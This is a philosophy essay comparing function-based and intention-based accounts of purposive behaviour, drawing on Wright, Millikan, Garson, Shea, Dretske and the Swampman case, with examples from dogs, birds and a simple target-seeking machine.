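# Function-based and intention-based accounts of behaviour shaped by selection or training

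## The question and the terms it turns on

Animals, people and machines do many things that look purposive. The behaviour tends to produce a particular result, and it continues because it has produced that result before. Philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour really has a purpose, and whether it counts as action, deception or communication, when the agent has no explicit intention as it acts. Function-based accounts ground purpose in the effects of earlier behaviour of the same type, while intention-based accounts ground it in the agent's aim at the time.

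Suppose a dog once barked at the back door, perhaps at a cat, and someone opened the door and the dog went out. Much the same thing happened over the following weeks, and now the dog barks at the door most evenings. We would naturally say that it barks in order to get out, but the two accounts disagree about what makes that true, if it is true. One answer is that the dog barks tonight because barking has opened the door before. The other points to something in the dog tonight, such as a desire to be outside and some grasp that barking will get it there.

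Both answers may be true of the same dog, which makes the difference between them easy to miss. But suppose a dog barks out of habit whenever it sees a closed door, without representing the garden at all. Its barking has a history of success, but the dog has no present aim of reaching the garden. Now suppose a second dog, which has watched the first, barks at the door because it wants to get into the garden. It has that aim even though it has never barked at the door before.

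Watching the finished performance often does not show which kind of dog one has. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's dog, Tony, had learned to lift the latch of a gate. As the blog Futility Closet recounts, Morgan imagined two observers arguing over whether the trick came from experience or from an understanding of how the gate worked. Morgan had seen the trick develop, but they had not. The American Kennel Club's *How You May Accidentally Be Encouraging Bad Behavior* describes a dog that barks at the doorbell and barks more when its owners yell. The article attributes the barking to a history of reinforcement, meaning consequences that made barking more likely the next time, rather than to any attempt to frustrate the owners.

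### Four claims about the barking

People who say that the dog barks to get out may have any of these in mind:

- The barking persists because of its effects.
- The barking has a purpose, namely getting out.
- The barking is an action of the dog, something the dog does.
- The dog barks intentionally.

*Stabilised behaviour* is behaviour that persists because earlier behaviour of the same type had certain effects. Hardly anyone thinks that this persistence by itself needs an intention, and Darwin showed how it could arise without a mind behind it. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) makes the Darwinian point that an organism can produce an output now partly because outputs of that type helped its ancestors to survive or reproduce. Someone who doubts that dogs have minds can accept this. The dispute is over purpose, action and intentional action.

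Something can persist because of its effects without obviously having a purpose. A log fire keeps burning because its flames ignite the next log, but nobody supposes that the flames are *for* heating logs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* contrasts fire, which is active with respect to the log it burns, with ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird, which act in a sense that fire does not. So either only some histories of effects confer purpose, or purpose comes from somewhere else. The two sides also can't use "purpose" as a neutral description to agree on before they argue. Jonathan Bennett argues in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that to credit an animal with a goal is already to explain its behaviour by that goal, and that attempts to define goals without this explanatory claim have failed badly.

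Breathing during sleep is a familiar example of purpose without action. Receptors in the brainstem and near the large arteries track the gases in the blood. When the levels drift, a control centre in the brainstem uses the diaphragm and rib muscles to change the depth and rhythm of breathing. *Agentially Controlled Action* treats this as flexible, goal-directed movement but mere behaviour, because a bodily subsystem controls it rather than the person. Taking a deep breath before a speech is an action, because the person does it. The paper also quotes Harry Frankfurt's definition, on which a movement is purposive when some independent mechanism is ready to correct its course if anything interferes. Ordinary breathing fits this definition but is not an action, so an account of action must also require that the corrections be the agent's own.

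*Minimal agency* is the least a creature must have for anything to be its own doing, and estimates of it vary widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Frankfurt's example of a spider crossing a table, in which the spider directs its legs and the movements have a purpose for the spider. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, suggests that philosophers have made such simple cases hard to understand by taking human intentional action as their model and working down. There is also a risk of claiming too much about agency. Some biologists and philosophers now ascribe it to every organism, with or without a nervous system, and hold that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it. *Biological agency* rejects this view as unsound and unsupported by current biology. One can accept that a spider acts and still think that ordinary biology can explain its acting.

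Whether an action must also be intentional is a separate question. People fiddle with their hair while reading, and this seems to be something they do, though perhaps not intentionally. Frankfurt and several later writers accept that it is an action but not an intentional one. Donald Davidson, by contrast, held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. He also held that intentional action requires beliefs and that animals have none, so on his view the dog at the door would seem not to act at all. Elizabeth Anscombe, the other founding figure of the modern debate, apparently allowed that animals can act intentionally, although not in the language-dependent way that people can. Intention-based accounts therefore differ on whether the dog acts.

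Some of this variation comes from the term "intentional action" itself. *Questions about intentional action* (2009) lists several things that a theory of intentional action might be a theory of, and shows that whether spiders qualify depends on which one is meant. Spiders act intentionally if the term means movement that the agent guides, but not if it means action done self-consciously and deliberately.

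### Intention, intentionality and function

Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean aboutness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* defines as the property that a thought has when it represents something. The term came into modern philosophy through Franz Brentano in the late nineteenth century. A belief that the shop closes at six has intentionality, and so does a street map, but neither is an intention. Shea warns readers in a footnote that the term has nothing to do with intentions. An intention is one kind of state that has intentionality. It concerns something to be done, and it commits the agent to doing it. If the dog sees the door as closed, its perception is about the door, but the dog may or may not intend anything.

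In function-based accounts, the *function* of a trait or behaviour is the past effect that explains why it is still there. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, and pumping blood is not about anything. A trait or behaviour can also keep its function when it fails to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that has the function of secreting melatonin even if a fault prevents it from doing so. By the same reasoning, barking at the door of an empty house still has the function of getting the door open.

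In everyday speech, "function" often means what a designer intended something to do, as when someone says that the function of a trackpad is to move the cursor. Such functions depend on someone's intentions, so using them to explain where purpose or aboutness comes from in the first place would be circular.

### "Explicit" and "at the time of action"

An *explicit intention* is a state, present when the agent acts, that represents the result the agent is aiming at and helps to produce and guide the act. It need not be spoken or even conscious, but it must exist in the agent and not only in an observer's description. For example, saying that a dog follows people around because she wants a biscuit may predict her movements very well, even if nothing inside her represents a biscuit. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports a similar distinction from the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha, between organisms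 that are agents and organisms that only act as if they were.

An internal state can represent a result without being an intention. When a person reaches for a cup, the motor system compares the position of the hand with a specification of where the hand should end up, and uses the difference to correct the movement. That specification is a *goal representation*: an internal state that specifies an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. Few people would call it the person's intention, which is to drink coffee. Much of the argument about animals and machines is over whether an internal state that specifies an outcome functions enough like an intention to count as one.

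"At the time of action" excludes intentions that the agent once had but no longer has. Someone may have decided years ago to lock the front door every night, and may now turn the key with no such intention remaining. The phrase also excludes other people's intentions, such as those of an owner who deliberately taught the dog to bark at the door, or an engineer who built a machine.

The phrase does not require a prior plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future, such as meaning to finish an essay by the end of the month, from an intention in action, which accompanies the act. A person who waves to a friend on impulse has an intention in action but no prior plan. Likewise, an intention that arose as the dog barked would be early enough.

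Both sides agree that past openings of the door influence tonight's bark only through some change they left in the dog. They disagree about whether the barking can be for getting out if the dog's present state does not represent getting out.

### Where purposive-looking behaviour comes from

Natural selection works on populations. Individuals vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and individuals whose behaviour helps them survive or reproduce leave more descendants. Over generations the helpful behaviour spreads, even if no individual learns anything. For example, plants that scatter their seeds in response to signs of the right season evolved that timing in this way.

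Learning from feedback happens within a single lifetime. An animal or person does something, and the consequence makes that behaviour more or less likely later. Shea describes people who learn to press one key for one picture and a different key for another, because correct presses earn points that they can exchange for money. Sometimes a single episode is enough for learning. Learning can also conflict with natural selection. For example, a rat will learn to press a lever that sends current into the reward centres of its brain, which does nothing for its survival or its offspring.

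Machine training starts with a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. The program produces an output, a scoring rule grades it, and an algorithm slightly changes the numbers in the direction that should improve the score. After many repetitions the program scores well, though nobody wrote the steps it follows. In some training the score depends on what the behaviour achieves, such as winning a game, and the process looks much like learning from reward. In other training the score measures only how well the output matches an example, such as the next word of an existing text.

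In deliberate design, someone has a result in mind and arranges parts to produce it, so no history of success is necessary. Shea gives the example of a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. An engineer could build it to do this reliably, but the robot's own successes could hardly keep the behaviour going. These sources can also be combined. An owner who deliberately rewards barking uses learning as a tool of design, and engineers do something similar when they choose a scoring rule.

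### Two families of theory

On function-based accounts, the barking is for getting out because earlier barking got the dog out, and that is why the dog still barks. The dog need not know about this history. Larry Wright gave the idea a general form in the 1970s. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske, Justin Garson and Nicholas Shea have since developed it, with different views about which kinds of history count.

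On intention-based accounts, the barking is for getting out only if getting out is the dog's aim as it barks. An agent's history may explain how it came to have its aim, but the aim makes the act purposive. Davidson explained intentional acts by the desires and beliefs that cause them. Anscombe appealed to the agent's own knowledge of what it is doing and why, and did not treat intention as a separate mental state behind the act. Michael Bratman made plans central, and Paul Grice explained what speakers mean by the effects they intend to have on their hearers.

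Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, compares the two families of accounts using a human case. Ashwin buys Sarah lilies, intending to cheer her up, and the question is whether his reason is that she likes lilies or that she appreciates flowers of any kind. The "Mentalist" (Butterfill's name for Davidson's side) looks for the belief on which Ashwin acts. The "Teleologist", in Millikan's version, looks for the condition that explains why earlier gifts like this succeeded, and so why Ashwin gives one now. Both accept that Ashwin has an intention, so they disagree about less here than in the case of the dog. Butterfill concludes that neither model fits every case. People running for a departing bus may never have settled whether they hope to reach it in time or to make the driver notice them, but their running is still purposive. At other times people act partly because they see what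 they are doing as reasonable. Infants, dogs and rats also act purposively, in Butterfill's view, though they show no sign of reflecting on reasons. If that is right, the dog at the door can have a purpose in barking without seeing its barking as reasonable.

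## Functions: how past effects give behaviour a purpose

When we say that a dog barks in order to get out, we explain its barking by something that happens later, the opening of the door. But causes do not come after their effects. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, points out that the puzzle is worse when the behaviour fails. A dog may bark to get out when nobody is home to open the door, and then we seem to be explaining its barking by an event that never happens.

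An intention would solve the puzzle of how a dog's bark can be explained by an effect that comes after it. Before barking, the dog would already want to be outside and expect barking to get it there. Function-based accounts instead explain the bark by the past effects of barking. The dog barks tonight because barking got the door opened last week. The cause still comes before the effect, and the explanation holds even if nobody comes to the door tonight.

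Larry Wright turned this idea into a definition in 1973. As Shea presents it, a thing S has the function F if F results from S's being there and S is there because it does F. The dog's habit of barking gets the door open, and the dog has the habit because barking gets the door open, so getting the door open is the habit's function. The definition doesn't refer to minds or evolution, and it applies to hearts as well as habits.

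Wright's definition also applies to things that have no purpose, as Christopher Boorse objected in 1976. Shea gives two examples. A small rock stays where it is on a stream bed because it holds a larger rock in place above it. A hose keeps leaking gas because the gas poisons anyone who comes close enough to mend it. Both meet Wright's conditions, but nobody thinks that the hose leaks in order to poison people. Having a purpose therefore seems to require more than persisting because of an effect.

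It is unclear whether Wright meant his "because" historically. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) points out that Wright refused to reduce "because X does Z" to a claim about what things like X did in the past. Wright also had a separate formula for goal-directed behaviour, on which an animal does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because it has that tendency. Millikan thinks that any threshold for how strong the tendency must be would be arbitrary. Most mating displays may well fail to attract a mate, but they are still for attracting mates. Later theorists in this tradition have generally made the "because" historical, but they disagree about which histories count.

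### Millikan's proper functions

Millikan calls the kind of function that amounts to a purpose a *proper function*, and in her rough statement of 1989 she gives two ways to have one.

To have a *direct* proper function F, an item must be a copy of earlier items that did F partly because of features it shares with them, and it must exist because they did F. Hearts exist now because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped spread the genes for hearts. Instinctive behaviour qualifies in the same way. The rock on the stream bed does not, since it isn't a copy of an earlier rock that held something up.

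If a device has the function of doing F, and normally does F by producing items of a certain kind, those items have F as a *derived* proper function. Capraru retells Millikan's example of the chameleon, whose colour-changing mechanism has the direct function of hiding it. If the chameleon sits on a shade of green that none of its ancestors met, the mechanism produces a pattern of pigment to match. That pattern may be new, but it has the derived function of hiding the chameleon against that green.

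Derived functions allow behaviour to have a purpose the first time it occurs. Millikan also uses them to account for intentions. She holds that conscious intentions have proper functions that coincide with their contents, so an intention to open a window has the function of getting the window open. She agrees that consciously intended action is one paradigm of purpose, but denies that it is the only one. She also denies that what a person intends is simply given to that person's consciousness. If she is right, intention-based accounts describe only one variety of function and are wrong to equate it with purpose in general.

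Capraru objects that the derived clause is an addition to Millikan's theory and does not follow from the direct one. One could say without contradiction that the chameleon's mechanism has the function of hiding the animal, that it has normally done this by making matching patterns, and that the present pattern has no function. The objection weakens Millikan's claim to have found a single phenomenon behind all talk of purpose, although it does not show that she gets any particular case wrong.

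Capraru also asks how much selection a function needs. Some restriction seems necessary. If a pig's ears once frightened off a wolf, and the pig therefore lived to have descendants, the descendants' ears are still not for frightening wolves. The natural explanation is that pigs' ears never spread by doing so. But in a hypothetical case from Philip Kitcher, a trait seems to keep its function without recent selection. Natural selection favoured a moth wing pattern long ago for camouflage. Recently a few moths with better patterns appeared, but insecticide happened to kill them. The old pattern has lately persisted by accident, yet it still seems to be for camouflage. Recent selection matters because functions can lapse, as with ostrich wings, which evolved from wings for flying but are no longer for flying. Peter Godfrey-Smith keeps the requirement of selection and accepts that many familiar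 claims about function may turn out false. Capraru drops that requirement but still ties function to history. On his proposal, the explanation of a thing's origin must involve its contributing to a state that its maker adjusts itself to reach, as a homing pigeon adjusts to the wind.

### Garson and selection by retention

Learned behaviour raises a separate difficulty because habits do not have offspring. Millikan says that her definition covers learned behaviour, but Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Justin Garson thinks her theory leaves out both the products of selection among nerve connections and behaviour shaped by operant conditioning, in which consequences strengthen or weaken a response.

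Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, therefore counts retention as well as reproduction. A trait's function is the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction, or differential retention, within a population. "Differential" means that some members of the population did better than others. Bourrat (2021) quotes the definition with slightly different wording, which refers to the reproduction or retention of the trait itself. That wording suits the dog better, since barking at the door led the dog to keep barking but did not keep it alive. Perhaps the dog also tried whining and scratching, and gave them up because nobody came. If so, barking was retained over these alternatives, and its function is the effect that caused it to be retained.

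The reference to a population is meant to limit what has a function, and critics have attacked it. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) replies by defining a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Barking and whining plausibly qualify, because a dog that is barking at the door is not whining. A lone rock that stays put belongs to no such population, so it has no function. Rocks in a crowded stream bed are a harder case, because they do shift and shelter one another.

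### Shea's three definitions

Shea doubts that any single formula can include the right histories and exclude the rocks, so he lists the histories that count. He also sets a condition that the present behaviour must meet. In his definitions, S is a system, such as an animal or a lineage of animals, and F is a type of output, which may be a movement, an action or a consequence of an action.

- F is a *robust outcome function* of S if and only if S produces F in response to a range of different inputs, and also does so in a range of different relevant external conditions.
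- F is a *stabilised function* of S if and only if one of three processes has systematically stabilised the production of F: (i) producing F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it; (ii) producing F contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce it; or (iii) S is an organism, and producing F contributed directly to its persistence.
- F is a *task function* of S if and only if F is a robust outcome function of S and, in addition, either F is a stabilised function of S or someone has intentionally designed S to produce F.

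In these definitions, a mechanism counts as responding to different inputs if it responds to both warmth and light, but not if it merely responds to both 20°C and 19.5°C. An external condition is relevant if it could affect whether the outcome occurs. For a plant scattering its seeds, the position of the nearest sunlit gap in the forest is relevant, but the alignment of the planets is not. A ball that shakes itself constantly will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but Shea excludes it because it does not respond to anything.

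"Directly" narrows down the chain of effects. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help keep the behaviour going, but only getting the grape does so directly. "Systematically" rules out flukes, such as the one in the example of the pig and the wolf.

The clause about persistence is the most unusual of the three. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. This often takes it out of danger, so the bacterium is here to tumble now partly because its earlier tumbles kept it alive. Shea admits that this kind of explanation is less specific than the others, because staying alive makes everything the bacterium does more likely, whereas learning strengthens one particular behaviour. He restricts the clause to organisms, which maintain a boundary,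 take in energy and continually rebuild themselves. This excludes the rock and the hose. He takes the category of organism from biology without defining it further.

His model case is Jayla, a mountain chickadee. Mountain chickadees are small North American birds that hide food and come back for it later. Jayla finds her stores from many starting points, in varied conditions and however they are hidden, so getting the food is a robust outcome. Natural selection favoured ancestors that recovered their food, Jayla has learned from recovering hers, and the food has kept her alive. Any one of these histories would be enough to make getting the food a stabilised function, and here all three do.

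The three clauses do not always apply together. When a rat learns to press a lever for brain stimulation, learning has stabilised the pressing, so the stimulation is a function of the behaviour by clause (ii), and also a task function if the rat obtains it robustly. The other two clauses do not apply, and the pressing is a disadvantage in evolutionary terms. Shea regards the rat as a marginal but real case. Some male spiders approach females that will eat them after mating, and the approach has an evolutionary function although it shortens the spider's life. Shea accepts such conflicts and does not look for one true function.

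That seems the right result for the rat, though a slightly uncomfortable one. It would be odd to deny that the rat presses the lever for the stimulation merely because the stimulation does it no good. But the example also shows that a stabilised function has little to do with welfare, since what a behaviour is *for*, in this sense, can be bad for the animal.

### Whose intention?

None of the histories in these definitions involves an intention in the animal. Shea deliberately defines robust outcomes without assuming that the system represents a goal. He also says that feedback can explain why a learned behaviour persists whether or not the animal represents the reward. The definitions don't rule out intentions either. A chickadee might intend to get the food, and getting it would still be a task function.

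In Shea's account, only the clause on design involves an intention, and that intention is the designer's. Shea imagines a person using a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch that turns on the heating after dark. Turning on the heating may then be a task function of the arrangement, because the person designed it to do that. The worm doesn't aim to turn on the heating, and natural selection didn't favour glow worms for doing so. To avoid circularity, Shea sets design aside when he explains where aboutness comes from.

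Millikan can be less cautious about artefacts because she thinks that intentions have proper functions of their own. An intention gets its function from a history, and a tool can inherit a function from the intention to make it. Her definition of function therefore needs no separate clause for purposes that come from a designer, but this is an advantage only to someone who already accepts her account of intentions.

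Millikan and Shea also have different aims in defining function. Millikan offers proper function as a theory of what purpose is, as a chemist offers H₂O as a theory of what water is. Shea wants a notion of function that will help explain what internal states represent, and he says he is not analysing biological function. Concluding from his definitions that the dog barks *in order to* get out therefore goes beyond what he claims for them. The conclusion may still be right, but it needs Millikan's thesis, or something like it, as an extra premise.

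### Swampman

The main objection to these theories is that they make purpose depend on the past. Philosophers usually illustrate it with Swampman, a creature Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule double of a living man. The double has a heart that pumps and eyes that guide him. But his heart was not reproduced from earlier hearts and has never kept anyone alive, so on a historical theory it is not *for* pumping blood.

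Millikan accepts this. In her version, a double of you appears beside you, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no proper function. She compares the double to fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to deceive people. In the real world, she says, nothing as complex as a human body ever turns up without the right history. Present organisation is therefore a reliable sign of function, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but it isn't what gives something a function. She argues that whatever has a purpose can fail at it, and that nothing in the double can fail or be defective, because no past performance sets a standard for it.

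Shea develops the point about failure with two systems that come into being by accident. Catcher reaches out and catches moving objects. Misser reaches slightly to the outside, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand. Both behave this way robustly and correct for disturbances. Nothing about Misser's present dispositions makes its behaviour a failure, though we are inclined to call it one. A random internal change could make Catcher behave exactly like Misser. If function depended only on what a system now does robustly, Catcher would then be succeeding at something new rather than breaking down. A human double with a robust habit of picking poisonous berries would also be succeeding.

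On Shea's theory, a system's history gives its behaviour a purpose, and that history can be short. Once Catcher has caught some objects and learned from the results, catching is its task, and a later change that made it miss would be a fault. The same goes for an accidental monkey that reaches for grapes and eats them. Shea contrasts this with standard theories, on which a creature with no evolutionary past would lack contentful states however long it lived and learned. He limits his claim to fairly simple, unconscious processes, and allows that a human double might have contentful conscious thoughts from the start.

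This reply makes the objection much smaller but does not remove it. Imagine a swamp dog, an accidental duplicate of the dog that barks at the back door. When it barks on its first evening, nothing in its past gives the barking a purpose. Once barking has got it let out on a few evenings, the function-based account says that it barks to get out. Yet the first bark may have come from the same brain state as the later ones, and the dog might have gone round to the window if nobody had answered. Many people will feel that it was already trying to get out on the first evening.

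An intention-based account seems able to give the duplicate's behaviour a purpose, provided that the duplicate really has a desire to get out. But Davidson introduced Swampman to argue that such a creature would have no thoughts, because it had never had the interactions with the world that determine what thoughts are about. So replacing past effects with a present intention avoids relying on history only if what the intention is about can also be settled without history.

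### Functions without a history

Several philosophers have tried to define function without reference to the past, each using the word in a different sense. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. This definition describes much scientific explanation well, as Millikan agrees, but it gives clouds the function of making rain within the water cycle, even though clouds have no purpose. It also ties function to what a thing is able to do, so a heart too diseased to pump would lose the function of pumping.

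Other theories define a behaviour's function by its future effects, as whatever effect would keep the behaviour going or help the animal to survive and reproduce. Shea gives two arguments against this approach. The first is that it produces far too many functions unless something limits which circumstances count, because almost any effect would be useful in some circumstances, and a clumsy act may save an animal's life through a string of lucky accidents. The obvious limit is to count only the circumstances in which the behaviour evolved or the animal learned it, but then function depends on history again. The second argument returns to the original puzzle. If a dog is barking, the likelihood of a later reward doesn't explain why, because a later reward cannot have caused the bark, whereas a reward last week can have helped to cause it.

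In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) thinks the historical theories have a worse problem, which is circularity. On these theories, my heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did. But Nanay thinks the most plausible way to group all these things as hearts is by their function, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Capraru's account suggests avoiding the circle by linking each organ to its predecessor through the way both develop, without mentioning what either is for. Learned behaviour seems to need even less, since a lasting change in one dog connects tonight's bark with last week's.

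On Nanay's alternative, a trait's function depends only on that individual trait and on what would happen if things were slightly different. Roughly, a trait has the function F if doing F would contribute to the organism's *inclusive fitness*, a measure of reproductive success that includes effects on relatives. More exactly, he compares possible worlds, or ways things might have been, other than the actual one. For the trait to have the function F, some fairly close world in which it does F and thereby adds to fitness must be closer than any in which it does F without adding to fitness. A diseased heart keeps its function, because pumping would help if the heart could do it. From the moment Swampman appears, his heart has the function of pumping blood.

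Nanay counts only fairly close worlds so that traits do not end up with too many functions. If wiggling my ears killed approaching predators, it would help me survive, but a world where that happens is too remote to count. He says that how close a world must be depends on the explanation we are after. This is a weakness, because whether a trait has a function now depends partly on our interests, and the appeal of both Millikan's theory and Shea's was that it did not. Shea's argument about causes also still applies, since only the lightning explains why Swampman has a heart, not the benefit he would get from its pumping.

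The theory also fits learned behaviour badly. A dog's evening in the garden may not affect its reproductive success, and the lever-pressing rat is harming its chances of reproducing. On Nanay's definition, neither behaviour would have the function that its history of reward suggests.

*Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* proposes an intermediate account, in which a trait's functions are what it is under selection pressure to do. This pressure depends on the present environment. The proposal extends to learning and the training of artificial neural networks, where a scoring rule takes the place of fitness. It handles the swamp dog better. In a house where barking gets doors opened, a dog that can learn is under pressure to bark from its first evening, so its first bark could already have a function. But the pressure can't explain that bark, because it has not yet acted on the dog.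 It can explain later barks, but by then the dog has a history.

### Does Shea's combination hold together?

One part of Shea's theory, robustness, concerns what a system can do now, and the other, stabilisation, concerns its past. Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, argues that the two parts do not combine. He criticises Shea's use of task functions to decide which systems have behaviour that calls for an explanation in terms of representations. Robustness is supposed to make Shea's theory stricter than its predecessors, but Sánchez identifies two readings of robustness and thinks neither is adequate.

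On a weak reading of "robust", almost any behaviour that natural selection has shaped is robust, so robustness adds nothing to stabilisation. Shea's examples fit this reading. He calls the tumbling of *E. coli* robust, and his example of something that isn't robust, the self-shaking ball, also has no history of selection.

The strong reading comes from Shea's example of a plant that opens its flowers by day and closes them at night. If it responds only to temperature, closing the flowers is an evolutionary function but not a task function. If it also responds to light, it has two ways of detecting nightfall, and closing becomes a simple task function. Robustness clearly adds something here, but we can find out that the plant has two ways of detecting nightfall by examining it, without asking about its ancestors. Sánchez concludes that the plant's present organisation now determines whether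 closing is a task function, and that its history no longer plays a part.

Shea replied to Sánchez, in a personal communication, that robustness and stabilisation are distinct but tend to occur together because of laws of nature, and that robustness comes in degrees. Sánchez objects that two things can regularly occur together without both being needed to settle a question, and that a theory meant to exclude some systems has to specify where robustness is present and where it is absent.

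He is right that Shea's definition leaves this unclear. Shea writes of "a range of different inputs" without saying how many, and tells us to look at the particular case. But it doesn't follow that history is irrelevant. Examining Catcher and Misser would show what each robustly does, but not that one of them had gone wrong. Perhaps we can tell from a system's present organisation that it is the kind of thing that pursues outcomes, but need its history to know which outcomes count as its successes. If so, the swamp dog's first bark already has the form of purposive behaviour, but on Shea's account it does not yet have a purpose.

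## Goals and contents fixed by a history of success

Hearts show that something can have a function without being about anything, let alone having a goal. *Teleosemantics*, the family of theories on which functions help to fix what an internal state or signal represents, tries to explain what more is needed. If it succeeds, the barking dog may have an internal state that is about the door, and perhaps another that specifies getting the door open, whether or not the dog has an intention.

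Functions help explain how an internal state can misrepresent something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If a state represented whatever causes it, this one would represent cats-or-paper, since cats cause it at other times, and the person would have made no mistake. But a thing can fail to perform its function. If the state's function is to occur when a cat is there, it occurred in error when the paper caused it.

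Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a recipe for finding the content of a state or signal R. If R leads a system to produce behaviour B, and B has the function of achieving an end E, then R represents the condition C under which B would achieve E. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle overhead, so the call represents an eagle. Papineau adds that the call would still represent an eagle even if passing clouds set off most of the calls. Natural selection could favour a call that is usually false, because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle may be fatal.

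Papineau's recipe also applies to states inside a single animal. Suppose that seeing the closed door puts the dog into a state that makes it bark, and that the function of the barking is to get the door opened. Barking achieves this only when someone is near enough to hear. So the recipe implies that the dog's state represents, roughly, that someone is there to open the door, and that it misrepresents when the house is empty.

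### The bird and the red pellets

Dretske used a similar idea to explain action, which he took to be behaviour that thought governs. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states his conditions for an output of type B to be an action:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

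Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system goes into a certain state, R, when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them good to eat. After enough repetitions, R comes to cause pecking. The third condition holds because there were pellets to eat when R occurred. If R had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would seldom have got the bird any food, and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that R now represents red pellets, and he is willing to call it the bird's belief that red pellets are in front of it.

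Two kinds of cause might then explain the pecking. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes a *triggering cause*, the event that comes before an effect and regularly leads to it, from a *structuring cause*, which makes the trigger have that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor to move, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. For the bird, a pellet coming into view triggers a peck. The structuring cause is the earlier period in which R occurred with pellets and pecking was rewarded. It explains why R leads to pecking rather than to preening or nothing.

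Daniel Dennett questioned why the connection has to come from learning, since evolution or design might do as well. One answer is that without this requirement, thermostats and plants would meet the conditions. Dretske discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must correlate with the season. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying on its own, and suggests adding that an agent must have some independence from the information that went into making it. Dretske also required learning because, as Shea reports, he thought that when natural selection has produced a behaviour, what the internal state indicates is irrelevant to the movements it causes. Shea thinks this is a mistake, and lets both natural selection and learning fix content. Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks the conditions are still too weak, because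 a program trained only to label pictures meets them.

In Dretske's account, R represents that pellets are there, and the history of reward explains what the pecking is for. His conditions don't require the bird to represent eating, so we have to look beyond them for a state that represents something to be done.

### Signals that describe and direct

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Millikan calls the beaver that slaps the *producer* of the signal and the beavers that dive its *consumers*. On her theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the splash represents danger because diving in response to splashes helped beavers in the past only when there was danger. The splash also has the function of making beavers dive, so it has both a *descriptive* content, which is correct if the danger is real, and a *directive*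 content, which the beavers satisfy by diving. Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Shea accepts Millikan's view that the honeybee's dance both describes where nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. He distinguishes the two kinds of content by what explains the success of the behaviour. A state has directive content if it contributes to that success by bringing a condition about, so there would be no point in producing it if the condition already held. It has descriptive content if it contributes because the condition already holds or soon will.

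Beliefs represent how things are, and desires guide what to do about it. Someone who learns that the British are coming still has to decide what to do, and the decision depends on what they want. A beaver's tail splash, by contrast, both indicates danger and makes other beavers dive, a response that natural selection has already matched to the danger. The beavers don't need a separate desire for safety to act on the signal, or an intention that settles which of several things to do.

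Because these signals are so simple, a creature that had only them could not use the information that there is danger for another purpose, such as leading a rival into trouble. But the same kind of state may be enough for the dog that barks out of habit whenever it sees a closed door. Its state could represent that someone is there to open the door and direct the dog to bark, without representing the garden.

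### A machine that returns to its target

For a clearer case of a state that specifies a result, Shea describes a toy machine that moves along a line. One register, *r*, tracks the machine's position, and another, *t*, holds a target. The machine calculates the difference, δ = *t* − *r*, which sets the speed and direction of its wheels. The motor system also works by comparison when it corrects a reaching hand.

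Shea's description has no numbers, but they are easy to supply. Let the target be 10 and the starting position 2, and suppose that each step covers half the remaining gap:

new position = *r* + (*t* − *r*)/2

The gap is 8 at first, so the machine moves 4 and reaches 6. The next steps take it to 8 and then 9. After *n* steps the gap is 8/2ⁿ, which never reaches zero, so a real machine would stop when the gap was too small to matter. If someone then pushes the machine to 14, the difference is 10 − 14 = −4. The minus sign reverses the wheels, and the machine goes back through 12 and 11 towards 10. Its builder did not have to anticipate the push, because the same subtraction corrects for it.

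This makes reaching 10 a robust outcome, but Shea doesn't yet count it as a success. He adds a power source at 10 and a simple way for the machine to learn. At first *t* changes at random from time to time, and the machine goes to whatever location *t* specifies. When the machine recharges, *t* stops changing. From then on it goes to 10 because going there recharged it, so reaching 10 is a task function.

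We can now explain the machine's failures as well as its successes. Suppose a fault makes *r* read 3 too high. The machine will stop at 7, where *r* reads 10 and the calculated difference is zero. It stops in the wrong place because *r* misrepresents where it is. If a fault changed *t* to 14 instead, the machine would go to 14 just as reliably, and only its history would make that a failure, as with Catcher when a random change made it miss.

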